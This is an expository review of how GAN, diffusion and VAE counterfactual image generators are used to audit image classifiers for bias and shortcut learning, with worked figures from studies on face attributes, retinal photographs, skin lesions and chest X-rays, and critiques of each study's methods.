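Newer explainers often use diffusion models, which raise the same question. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) made counterfactual photographs of the retina for a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease. They added noise to a photograph and used a diffusion model to remove it. At each step, the classifier's gradient (the direction of change that raises its score for the target class) steered the image, and a penalty kept it close to the original.

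An ordinary classifier's gradients were usually too weak to add visible signs of disease. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore combined them with gradients from a second classifier, trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. This made the images clearer but made it harder to identify the source of a change, which may now be the diffusion model or either classifier. The second classifier was also less accurate, at 74% against 81% with healthy and diseased eyes weighted equally.

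The researchers tested whether the images looked real and showed recognisable disease. Ten specialists tried to pick the generated image out of three and succeeded 36% of the time, barely above the 33% expected by chance. Five ophthalmologists then graded photographs as healthy or diseased, with 81% accuracy on real ones and 78% on generated ones. These results are impressive for teaching or talking to patients, the uses the researchers have in mind, but they don't show that the classifier relies on the features that changed.

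One observation does suggest that the generator influenced the results. When guided only by the ordinary classifier, the diffusion model added barely noticeable lesions to healthy eyes but still removed lesions from diseased ones. The removal may have come partly from the diffusion model's own tendency to produce retinas without lesions. Running the same process without guidance would test this, because the classifier could not then be the cause of any lesions disappearing.

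One way to avoid the problem is to use the same model for classification and explanation. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) describes a diffusion model that reconstructs a scan under each possible diagnosis and selects the diagnosis with the smallest error. The model can also redraw the scan to show another diagnosis. If it adds a device, the association between the device and the diagnosis was at least learned by the model that makes the diagnosis. But this approach can't explain a different classifier that a hospital already uses.

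Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, give inherited bias as one reason for not generating images. Their system explains a classifier that labels photographs as private or public. It represents a photograph as a list of numbers, subtracts the direction for a word such as "baby", and checks whether the label changes. The numbers also come from a trained model, so some of the problem remains. In their own example, subtracting "baby" also weakened related ideas such as "one year old". That is reasonable for near-synonyms, but subtracting a medical device could also weaken the disease that usually accompanies it.

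*AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough tests of a generator. It examines whether a chest X-ray classifier's diagnosis would change if the patient's race were different. A diffusion model removes information about race from its internal representation of an X-ray, then redraws the image with each of three race labels. The audit reports a bias if the diagnoses differ by more than chance would explain. A biased generator could make a fair classifier look unfair by changing the lungs along with the racial cues.

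Ma and colleagues checked the generator in several ways:

- Networks that distinguished real X-rays of two racial groups with an AUC of at least 0.96 fell to between 0.55 and 0.59 when converted images replaced one group.
- Networks trained to tell real images from converted ones reached only 0.54 to 0.58, so the conversion left few detectable artefacts.
- Networks that tried to read race from the internal code fell from between 0.79 and 0.89 to between 0.50 and 0.55 after the removal step.

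On artificial data with a known right answer, the audit detected 96.1% of the biased classifiers but also flagged 22.0% of the nearly unbiased ones. On the two X-ray datasets, it flagged 15.3% and 14.7% of the least biased classifiers. Some of these flags may have been correct, because a "nearly unbiased" classifier could still depend somewhat on race. The X-ray figures are not fully independent, because the researchers used the same diffusion model's code to decide which classifiers counted as biased. The artificial data provided an independent answer, but it consisted of lists of numbers instead of images.

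For comparison, Ma and colleagues adapted a GAN-based method from *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), a paper that warns of "unknown failure modes" in its generator. The method relies on a structural causal model, which is a diagram specifying which attributes affect which. The adapted method raised more false alarms than the diffusion method, as did a version of the diffusion model without the step that removes race.

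Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their audit could find bias in a fair classifier, or miss it in an unfair one, if race remains in the code or if the generator produces something that looks like disease. They recommend that radiologists inspect the images. Their test for artefacts used only healthy patients, so it could detect whether the generator often added signs of disease but not whether it removed them. Radiologists could check for removal by grading the disease in sick patients' X-rays before and after conversion.

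## Testing a face classifier with GAN-edited faces

An auditor can't tell whether beards affect a smile detector just by comparing its error rates on photographs of people with and without them, because the two groups also differ in gender and age, and either could explain a gap. A GAN offers a more direct test because it can add a beard to a face. If the detector's output then changes, the beard must be the reason, provided that the GAN changed nothing else. But a GAN trained on photographs in which beards accompany other features may change those features too, and then the auditor can't tell which change affected the output.

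### Smiles, beards and makeup

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) tested a smile classifier this way in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*. They trained the classifier and a GAN on CelebA, where the classifier was about 89% accurate. The GAN's generator turns a code $z$ of 128 numbers into a face $G(z)$. To get codes for real photographs, they kept the generator fixed and trained an encoder to recover $z$ from $G(z)$. The test then had four steps.

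1. Infer codes for 800 photographs that have an attribute, such as heavy makeup, and 800 that don't.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of codes.
3. Take the direction $d$ at right angles to the boundary between them, scaled to length 1.
4. Generate random faces $G(z)$ and their edited versions $G(z+d)$, and run the smile classifier on both.

If $f(x)$ is the classifier's probability that face $x$ is smiling, its average sensitivity to the edit is

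$$S_f(d) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

A second measure counts changed answers. With $y(x)$ as the yes-or-no answer at a cut-off of 0.5, the share of smiling faces that stop counting as smiling is

$$S_y^{1 \to 0}(d) = \Pr\big[y(G(z+d)) = 0 \mid y(G(z)) = 1\big]$$

and $S_y^{0 \to 1}$ is the share that change the other way.

| Direction of the edit | Not smiling to smiling | Smiling to not smiling |
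|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Young | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

Facial hair made the classifier less likely to detect a smile, and makeup made it more likely. Denton and colleagues inspected example images and found that most of these edits left the mouth nearly the same. The edit for high cheekbones did change the mouth, so its effect on the classifier's output can't be used to measure bias. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) describes a similar risk for methods that search for edits that change a classifier's output. Without extra constraints, the search may change the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect.

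Denton and colleagues list the classifier's errors on real photographs in an appendix, and these mostly show the same biases as the tests with GAN-edited faces. The classifier wrongly detected a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and on 12.3% of those without. It missed 13.0% of smiles on faces with a goatee and 6.7% on the rest. These figures don't depend on a GAN, so the bias is probably real.

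Its cause is less certain. Moving along the makeup direction sometimes also removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. The classifier may be reacting to makeup, to one of these other features, or to a combination, and we can't tell which from the real photographs because the same features occur together there. Denton and colleagues suggest having people rate the edited faces to separate the classifier's bias from the generator's. They chose not to edit faces along CelebA's "male" attribute, partly because this would only change a set of features that happen to accompany that label in Hollywood photographs.

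### Why one direction changes several attributes

A simplified model shows how a correlation in the training data becomes a side effect of an edit. Suppose the code space has one direction, $w_g$, along which faces gain glasses, and another, $w_t$, along which they gain hats, both of length 1. The GAN draws its codes from a standard normal distribution, so across all generated faces the correlation between the glasses score $w_g \cdot z$ and the hat score $w_t \cdot z$ is

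$$c = w_g \cdot w_t$$

A step of length $s$ along $w_g$ raises the glasses score by $s$ and the hat score by $cs$. If hats and glasses have a correlation of $c = 0.6$ in the generated faces, a step of 2 towards glasses also raises the hat score by 1.2. In this model, the side effect comes entirely from the correlation the GAN inherited from its training data, and a GAN that amplified the correlation would have larger side effects.

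Denton and colleagues reduced the problem by balancing gender and using equal numbers of smiling faces with and without each attribute. As a result, smiling doesn't help the linear classifier detect makeup. But this method helps only with the attributes researchers choose to balance, and the changes to beards and hair show that balancing gender did not fully work.

### Correcting the direction

Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2021), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, removed the side effect from the direction itself. Their aim was to train fairer classifiers, such as a hat detector that doesn't rely on glasses. For each generated face they made a twin with the opposite glasses score and the same hat score:

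$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{w_g \cdot z + b_g}{1 - c^2}\,\big(w_g - c\,w_t\big)$$

Here $b_g$ sets the position of the glasses boundary. The last bracket is the glasses direction with its hat component removed, so moving along it leaves the hat score unchanged. The rest of the formula makes the step just long enough to reverse the sign of the glasses score.

This step has to be longer when the correlation is stronger. Its length is $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times that in the uncorrelated case, a factor of 1.25 at $c = 0.6$, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. A long step can end at a code unlike those the GAN was trained on, from which it may generate poor faces. This may be why the method did best on attributes that men and women have at fairly similar rates. For those attributes, men's and women's rates of missed detections differed by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for a rival method that trains a separate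 classifier for each gender. For attributes found mostly in one gender, the difference was 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for the rival method.

For 14 attributes with reasonably consistent labels, adding 160,000 pairs of faces to the training photographs reduced the gap from 16.7 points to 13.9. Each figure is uncertain by about 5 points, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks. Adding only the unedited GAN faces made the classifiers less fair than adding nothing. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that these faces may have been badly labelled or more skewed than CelebA. Greater skew would mean that the GAN had amplified CelebA's bias, but they did not measure the proportions in the GAN faces.

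Ramaswamy and colleagues also repeated Denton and colleagues' test and found a reason for auditors to be cautious. Masculine faces with arched eyebrows make up 2.3% of the training images in CelebA. Edits meant to produce this combination changed the ordinary classifier's eyebrow score by 0.41, compared with 0.09 for edits meant to produce feminine faces without arched eyebrows, which make up 33.7%. The classifier may be more biased on rare combinations, but the GAN may also have failed to keep the eyebrows arched. Ramaswamy and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

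Their correction has a weakness, because the hat and glasses directions come from labels that classifiers produced after training on the same unbalanced photographs. If the hat classifier is more likely to label a face as wearing a hat when it has glasses, $w_t$ tilts towards glasses, and a face that loses its glasses will need more of a hat to keep its score.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, avoided this by using human annotators. They used the annotators' labels for random StyleGAN2 faces to find the directions, and had the edited faces labelled as well so that the audit could account for unintended changes. They built grids of matching faces that varied in, for example, skin tone and hair length, and used them to test two gender classifiers.

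The usual audit compares error rates on photographs. With photographs of members of six parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa, it suggested biases by gender and skin colour. The test with edited faces pointed instead to biases by gender, hair length, age and facial hair. Almost no light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs have short hair, so an effect of hair length could look like an effect of skin colour.

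This is a good reason to doubt the first result, but it doesn't prove that skin colour is irrelevant. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that StyleGAN2, which was trained on FFHQ, generated mostly white faces. Steering it towards darker skin only partly corrected this. Annotations can also correct only for the features that annotators are asked about.

### Deciding which attributes should change together

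Sometimes a side effect is right. If an auditor asks what a classifier would make of the same person at 70, the hair should probably turn grey. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma dealt with this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* by giving their GAN-based system, ImageCFGen, a structural causal model. Besides the diagram, with its arrows from cause to effect, the model has an equation for each affected attribute, such as

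$$\text{GrayHair} = g(\text{Young}, \epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is random variation between people. ImageCFGen edits a photograph $x$ with attributes $a$ in three steps.

1. An encoder infers the code $z = E(x, a)$, which should hold everything about the photograph that the attributes leave out.
2. The causal model changes the requested attribute and recalculates the attributes that depend on it, giving a new list $a_c$.
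3. The generator draws the counterfactual $x_c = G(z, a_c)$.

If the causal graph has an arrow from age to hair colour, making a person older can turn their hair grey, but changing their hair to grey doesn't make them older.

Dash and colleagues used this to audit a classifier trained on CelebA's "attractive" label. They compared each edited face with the system's own reconstruction of the unedited one, because the encoder doesn't reproduce photographs exactly and the classifier might react to the difference. If $y_r$ is the answer for the reconstruction and $y_c$ the answer for the counterfactual, with 1 meaning "attractive", then

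$$\text{bias} = \Pr(y_r = 0,\, y_c = 1) - \Pr(y_r = 1,\, y_c = 0)$$

| Edit | Answers that changed | Of these, changed to "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
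| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |

Pale skin moved the classifier towards "attractive" with every hair colour. (In the paper's text, most of the changed answers for blond hair with pale skin go the other way, but the table and the reported bias of 0.073 both show a shift towards "attractive".) Brightening the whole image changed more answers than any other edit, but about equally in both directions, so overall brightness doesn't explain the effect of pale skin.

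The causal model controls the list of attributes that goes into the generator but not what the generator draws, so it doesn't guarantee that only the skin changed. If pale faces in CelebA tend to wear more makeup, the generator may have learned to draw makeup whenever the list includes pale skin. Human raters could not distinguish the counterfactuals from the reconstructions, which is evidence that the faces looked equally realistic, but not that the edits left other features unchanged.

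Dash and colleagues also retrained the classifier to reduce its bias, adding a penalty for giving a face and its counterfactual different scores. For black hair with pale skin, the bias fell from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. The same doubt applies to this result, because the same generator supplied the faces for both training and the audit. The classifier may have learned to ignore whatever that generator changes, whether or not it is skin colour.

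The results also depend on the causal graph that someone supplies. An audit for age bias will include the classifier's response to grey hair only if the graph has an arrow from age to hair. ImageCFGen then estimates the equations from the dataset, so if many older actresses in CelebA dye their hair, the system will give grey hair to too few of the people it ages. Even a correct graph may not be enough, because two causal models can fit every observation and experiment equally well and still imply different things about what a particular person would have looked like. Dash and colleagues call their system an early prototype that is not suitable for deployment.

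### Editing images when 95% follow one pattern

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, tried to edit one attribute in datasets where it almost always comes with another. A confounder is a common cause that makes two attributes occur together though neither causes the other. They first define how much one attribute reveals about another beyond what it causes:

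$$I(Z_i \to Z_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(Z_i \mid Z_j)}{p(Z_i \mid do(Z_j))}\right]$$

The symbol $do(Z_j)$ means setting $Z_j$ by hand, as when a researcher recolours a digit. If neither attribute affects the other, recolouring a digit doesn't change its shape, so $p(Z_i \mid do(Z_j)) = p(Z_i)$. Adding the measures for both directions then gives

$$I(Z_i \to Z_j) + I(Z_j \to Z_i) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(Z_i, Z_j)}{p(Z_i)\,p(Z_j)}\right] = 2\,I(Z_i; Z_j)$$

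which is twice the mutual information, a standard measure of how much two variables reveal about each other. One can calculate it from the data without knowing the confounder. The result doesn't hold for attributes such as age and grey hair, where one does cause the other.

Reddy and colleagues use ordinary correlation to measure confounding and describe it as proportional to mutual information, which is not quite right. For two evenly split yes-or-no attributes, lowering the correlation from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the mutual information by nearly three quarters. Correlation is still a reasonable guide to which dataset is more confounded.

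To see how the editing works, suppose nearly all 7s are red and nearly all red digits are 7s. The researchers collect the few red digits that are not 7s and train a CycleGAN to turn them into red 7s. Both sets are red, so the discriminator does not reward changing the colour. Given a green 3, the trained network should then return a green 7, the kind of image the dataset lacks.

With so few examples on one side, an ordinary CycleGAN may still change the wrong feature. The researchers therefore added two fixed, pre-trained networks to the loss. $L_1$ represents the attribute that should change and $L_2$ the one that should stay:

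$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CycleGAN} + \alpha\big(-\ell(L_1(x), L_1(G_1(x))) + \ell(L_2(x), L_2(G_1(x))) + \dots\big)$$

Here $G_1$ is the forward generator, $\ell$ grows with the distance between two representations, and the dots stand for the same two terms in the return direction.

The researchers evaluated the edited images by adding them to a classifier's training set. They built three sets of digit images in which the colours or textures corresponded to the digit 95% of the time, and tested the classifier on digits without that pattern. On CelebA, the classifier had to recognise hair colour, and every test photograph showed a blond man.

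| Method | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.4% | 43.3% | 28.3% | 70.6% |
| Conditional GAN | 41.9% | 30.7% | 17.5% | 71.0% |
| Conditional VAE | 49.6% | 42.0% | 34.2% | 71.5% |
| Conditional β-VAE | 51.2% | 51.6% | 33.9% | 74.3% |
| AugMix | 47.4% | 44.9% | 26.3% | 71.9% |
| CutMix | 20.4% | 23.1% | 12.1% | 73.7% |
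| Invariant risk minimisation | 55.3% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 72.3% |
| Counterfactual generative network | 42.2% | 47.5% | 43.8% | 69.3% |
| Modified CycleGAN | 65.6% | 92.4% | 77.7% | 79.6% |

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and rebuild images. AugMix distorts training images, and CutMix pastes parts of them together. Invariant risk minimisation learns features that predict the label equally well in different settings. The counterfactual generative network uses separate GANs for shape, texture and background.

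The gains on digits are large. Every digit classifier did worse with the conditional GAN than with ordinary training, as we would expect if the GAN only generated more images that follow the pattern. But the table doesn't include an unmodified CycleGAN, so it doesn't show how much the two extra networks helped.

The result for blond men is weaker evidence. Everyone in that test is blond, so a classifier that labeled every face blond would score 100%. The researchers had added 10,000 generated images of blond men to the training set, which may have made the classifier more likely to label anyone blond. Testing it on dark-haired men would have shown whether that happened.

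The method also needs some images that break the pattern, because the CycleGAN would have nothing to train on if every red digit were a 7. The StarGAN method described earlier worked on digits without any such images.

### Separating what should change from what should stay

In *FairFaceGAN*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2020) redesigned a StarGAN-like translator so that it would not change gender, age or race. In their examples, StarGAN and a related model, Fixed-Point GAN, added moustaches to women, put makeup on men, changed skin colour or made people look older when used to make other edits.

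FairFaceGAN's encoder splits its code into two parts, $h_{tr}$ for the attribute to edit and $h_{tu}$ for everything else. One classifier tries to read the requested attribute $a_t$ from each part. The encoder should help the first and defeat the second:

$$\mathcal{L}_{fp} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_1(a_t \mid h_{tr}) + \log p_2(a_t \mid h_{tu})\big]$$

A second loss penalises changes in gender, age and race, as represented by a network trained on another set of faces. CelebA has no labels for race or exact age, so the researchers could not train that network on CelebA alone.

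They measured success with the Fréchet protected attribute distance (FPAD), which compares that network's representations of the faces before and after editing. A lower distance is better, and the figures are averages over edits to five attributes, including blond hair and baldness.

| Model | FPAD | Accuracy of the requested edit | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 25.9 | 92.1% | 10.2 |
| Fixed-Point GAN | 24.5 | 91.0% | 6.9 |
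| FairFaceGAN, split code only | 13.9 | 90.6% | 10.7 |
| FairFaceGAN, second loss only | 20.8 | 92.1% | 7.0 |
| FairFaceGAN, both | 4.4 | 89.7% | 10.0 |
| FairFaceGAN, both and a perceptual loss | 7.2 | 90.7% | 9.8 |

Each change helped on its own, but the two together worked far better. A likely reason is that most blond people in CelebA are women, so gender is a clue to hair colour. To stop a classifier from predicting hair colour from $h_{tu}$, the encoder has to remove some information about gender, which $h_{tu}$ should preserve. The second loss counteracts this by training the encoder to keep that information.

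FPAD favors the versions trained with the second loss, because the network that scores them also helped to train them. The version with only the split code did not have this advantage, and its distance was still about half of StarGAN's. A study with 73 participants provides more independent support. When choosing the face that best preserved these attributes, participants picked FairFaceGAN 54% of the time, Fixed-Point GAN 34% and StarGAN 11%.

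Hwang and colleagues also used the edited faces to train an attractiveness classifier. Without them, its recognition rate was 22 percentage points higher for women labelled attractive than for men with the same label. The gap rose to 27 points with StarGAN's edits and fell to 11 with FairFaceGAN's. But the percentages imply that only 39 men in the test set were labelled attractive, so nearly all of the improvement with FairFaceGAN comes from the classifier recognising four more of them.

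### Attributes that become more pronounced

An edit can also exaggerate an attribute that it was supposed to leave unchanged. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) call this attribute amplification, and they found it in chest X-rays edited by a variational autoencoder, not a GAN. It differs from amplifying an imbalance because the proportions can stay the same while each image becomes more extreme.

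The researchers measured the effects of image edits using networks trained to read race, sex and disease from real X-rays. The disease network had an AUC of 94.2% on real images. Editing the patient's sex should not affect disease, but it raised the network's AUC to 97.8% by making healthy patients look healthier and sick patients look sicker.

The cause was a training step that rewards the generator when these networks recognise the desired attributes. Suppose a patient has mild fluid around the lungs and the disease network gives a probability of 0.65. Changing the patient's sex in the image should leave that at 0.65, but the training target is the label, 1, so the generator learns to add more fluid. Skipping the step avoided the problem but left the intended edits too weak. The fix was to keep the label as the target for the edited attribute and use the original probability, such as 0.65,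 for the other attributes. This reduced the rise in disease AUC after an edit to sex from 3.6 points to 0.3.

An auditor could easily mistake this exaggeration for bias, since even a fair disease classifier would change its scores when the patient's sex changed. An average such as $S_f$ might not show the problem, because higher scores for sick patients and lower scores for healthy ones can cancel out. The dataset's imbalance does not cause the exaggeration. GANs that learn from a classifier's labels could exaggerate attributes in the same way, though Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues did not test any.

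In diffusion models, a version of the problem arises after training. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace it to guidance, which applies a single strength setting to every attribute in the request. In one example, a request for a smile also made the person look older and added glasses. The model had no label for glasses, so they may have appeared because they are associated with age.

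Their solution splits the attributes into groups $a^{(m)}$, each with its own strength $\omega_m$:

$$p^{\omega}(x \mid a) \propto p(x) \prod_m p(a^{(m)} \mid x)^{\omega_m}$$

The edited attribute and any attributes it causes get strong guidance, and all others get weak guidance. When sex was edited in chest X-rays, ordinary guidance raised the AUC by 10.7 points for an attribute that should have stayed the same. Using separate strengths reduced that increase to 0.6 points, while the 2024 remedy, tested on its own type of model, left an increase of 5.7 points.

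The formula assumes that the groups are independent once the image is known, and the researchers advise putting strongly entangled attributes in the same group. Attributes in a group share one strength, so the method helps least where two attributes are strongly correlated in the training data. Like ImageCFGen, it also needs a causal graph or some other grouping in advance. The researchers also mention a 2024 alternative that uses masks to guide different regions of an image separately. A mask could stop a change of hair colour from altering the mouth, but it would help little with age, which affects the whole face.

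Models that edit images from text instructions still have this problem. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) tested such models on CelebA faces and brain scans and found that they often changed unrelated attributes and that they ignored attributes that vary by degree, such as brain volume.

Checking for such changes is difficult. *Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* points out that measuring the distance between the original and the edited image favours editing models that change almost nothing. Researchers therefore tend to use a classifier to check whether, for example, the person's sex changed. If that classifier learned from photographs in which women wear makeup and men don't, it may report a change of sex when the edit only added lipstick.

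## Skin photographs and X-rays: copying the marks left by data collection

Medical images often show traces of how they were taken, such as a ruler laid beside a mole or a letter on an X-ray marking the patient's left side. If a mark is more common with one diagnosis than another, a GAN can learn the association. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, counted such marks by hand in real and generated photographs of skin lesions. Their GANs generated too many frames around malignant lesions. They also generated more rulers beside benign lesions than malignant ones, the reverse of the real photographs.

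### Frames, rulers and hair

The photographs came from the 2019 and 2020 challenges of the ISIC Archive, a public collection of skin images. The training set had 26,033 benign lesions and 4,085 malignant ones. Mikołajczyk and colleagues used StyleGAN2-ADA to train one conditional GAN and two unconditional GANs. The conditional GAN trained on both classes and takes the desired class as an input, while the unconditional GANs each trained on one class.

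An annotator with over four years' experience with the collection then labelled 1,000 benign and 1,000 malignant images from each source. A frame is a border around the picture, including edges that fade to black. "Other" includes gel, air bubbles, pen marks and dust.

| Artefact | Real, benign | Real, malignant | Conditional, benign | Conditional, malignant | Unconditional, benign | Unconditional, malignant |
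|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 5.7% | 25.1% | 8.4% | 36.5% | 7.8% | 38.1% |
| Ruler | 21.1% | 28.7% | 18.6% | 11.0% | 9.4% | 4.1% |
| Normal hair | 46.7% | 44.4% | 31.9% | 22.3% | 19.0% | 23.4% |
| Dense hair | 11.0% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Short hair | 4.5% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Other | 20.1% | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.8% | 25.7% | 19.7% |
| None | 26.9% | 14.1% | 35.2% | 32.8% | 41.2% | 28.9% |

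Frames were more common on malignant lesions than on benign ones by 19 percentage points in the real photographs, 28 in the conditional GAN's images and 30 in the unconditional GANs' images. The ratio changed less. Frames were 4.4 times as common on malignant lesions in the real photographs, 4.3 times in the conditional GAN's images and 4.9 times in the unconditional GANs' images. The conditional GAN produced nearly 50% more frames in both classes, so it amplified the association when measured by the difference but not when measured by the ratio.

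The type of frame is clearer evidence of amplification. Both versions put large black or strongly shaded frames only on malignant lesions. Benign images had only faint shading at the edges or borders a few pixels wide. Mikołajczyk and colleagues did not count large frames separately in the real photographs, so the size of the amplification is unknown.

Other associations weakened or reversed. Gel, pen marks and similar artefacts were twice as common on real malignant lesions as on benign ones, but the difference nearly disappeared in images from the conditional GAN and reversed in those from the unconditional GANs. Both versions produced pen marks only on benign lesions. The reversal for rulers is too large to be sampling error in the 1,000 images, although retraining the GANs on the same photographs might give different results.

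Mikołajczyk and colleagues concluded that GANs amplify strong biases and reduce weak ones, perhaps depending on how many examples of an artefact the training set contains. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because rulers were slightly more common than frames on real malignant lesions, yet the GANs drew more frames and far fewer rulers. Hair also became rarer, although it was the most common artefact. A frame is large and always at the edge of the picture, whereas a ruler has fine markings and a hair is a thin line, so how easily a GAN can draw a feature may matter as much as how often that feature appears in the training data.

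### Adding an artefact to every test image

These counts describe the generated images but not what a classifier learns from them. To test classifiers, Mikołajczyk and colleagues used counterfactual bias insertion, a method from Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*. Suppose some of the dogs in a training set are behind bars but none of the cats are. To find out whether a classifier treats bars as a sign of a dog, one adds bars to every test image and counts the changed answers. For a classifier $f$ and $N$ test images, the switch rate for artefact $a$ is

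$$\text{switch rate}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(I_a(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

where $I_a(x_i)$ is image $x_i$ with the artefact added. Adding an artefact is easier than removing one, because a frame or hair may cover part of the lesion. In the 2020 experiment, adding black frames changed 22% of predictions from benign to malignant.

For the GAN study, the researchers used five frames, five rulers and five examples of each type of hair, and added each one to all 7,530 test photographs. They compared classifiers trained on real photographs, on real photographs plus 15,000 generated malignant images, and on generated images alone. The table gives the average switch rate for each type of artefact, calculated from the published counts.

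| Training images | Frame | Ruler | Dense hair | Normal hair | Short hair | F1 before insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.920 |
| Real + unconditional GAN | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.915 |
| Real + conditional GAN | 3.0% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 0.897 |
| Conditional GAN only | 3.9% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 0.804 |
| Unconditional GAN only | 5.5% | 2.0% | 14.5% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 0.760 |

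If the annotated samples are typical, a frame was a much better clue to cancer in the mixed sets than in the real training set. An estimated 41% of framed lesions in the real set were malignant, compared with about 82% after adding the unconditional GAN's images and 81% after adding the conditional GAN's. Surprisingly, the share of benign lesions that switched to malignant fell from 1.6% to 0.6% with the unconditional GAN's images but rose to 2.8% with the conditional GAN's.

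The number of frames was nearly the same in both mixed sets, so it can't explain this difference. Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest that the unconditional GANs learned more consistent images because each was trained on only one class. Some of the apparent benefit could also come from selection, since they tried several ways of mixing the images and reported the one with the best scores. The effect also varied greatly between frames. For the classifier trained on real photographs, the number of switches averaged 129 across only five frames, with a standard deviation of 119.

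Rulers were more common on real malignant lesions, but adding one rarely made a benign lesion look malignant to the classifier trained on real photographs. It switched the prediction for only 0.07% of benign lesions to malignant, and for 7.5% of malignant lesions to benign. Counting artefacts is therefore not enough to predict how they affect a classifier. The pasted rulers may have covered informative parts of some lesions, or the classifier may have learned something about rulers that the annotations don't record.

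Switch rates also depend on the classifier and the frames used. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) tested three kinds of network on ISIC photographs, and inserting a frame switched the prediction for almost all benign lesions to malignant. The F1 score fell by 12.7 points for the least affected network and 56.6 points for the most affected. Pasting frames and rulers into the training photographs reduced the number of switches without using a GAN.

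### From generated lesions to translated ones

All these GANs generated images from noise to supply extra training data. A GAN that translated benign lesions into malignant ones would learn from the same difference in frames, which appear in 25.1% of the malignant photographs and 5.7% of the benign ones. To match the real malignant set, it would have to add a frame to at least 19 of every 100 benign photographs.

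Image translation may be less prone to losing rulers and hair, because a translator can copy them from its input, whereas these GANs had to generate them without an input image. But translators can still lose features, as pSp did when it dropped glasses that were plainly visible.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate collections

A translator's output can reveal patterns in its training data even when it is a misleading guide to a classifier. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used CycleGANs to find out how X-rays of people with COVID-19 differed from other X-rays. Several research groups had reported neural networks that detected the disease accurately. Many of their datasets took all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis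 perfectly. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), published when the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

DeGrave and colleagues built a similar dataset. They took the positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. Classifiers trained on this dataset lost half of their performance when tested on a second dataset from one region of Spain. Those trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the first dataset.

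For each dataset, the researchers then trained a CycleGAN to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and back. No classifier took part in this training. The translations changed three things:

- The lungs became more opaque or clearer on both sides, which is a real sign of the disease.
- Letters marking the left or right side, and other annotations, appeared or disappeared.
- The brightness of the image's borders changed, probably because the sources differed in how patients stood or how staff took the X-rays.

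Averages of the real images in each collection confirmed that the side markers and borders differed between the sources. To test whether the classifiers used the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a real positive X-ray and a real negative one. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image (a change of 13.85 in log-odds) and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging from the p-values, only four of these had a larger effect than the markers on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where they appear in many positive ones, raised the odds about 700-fold.

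The control makes this good evidence that the classifier responded to the marker itself and not to the edges of a pasted patch. But the published figures come from single examples, so they don't show how often a marker would determine the diagnosis.

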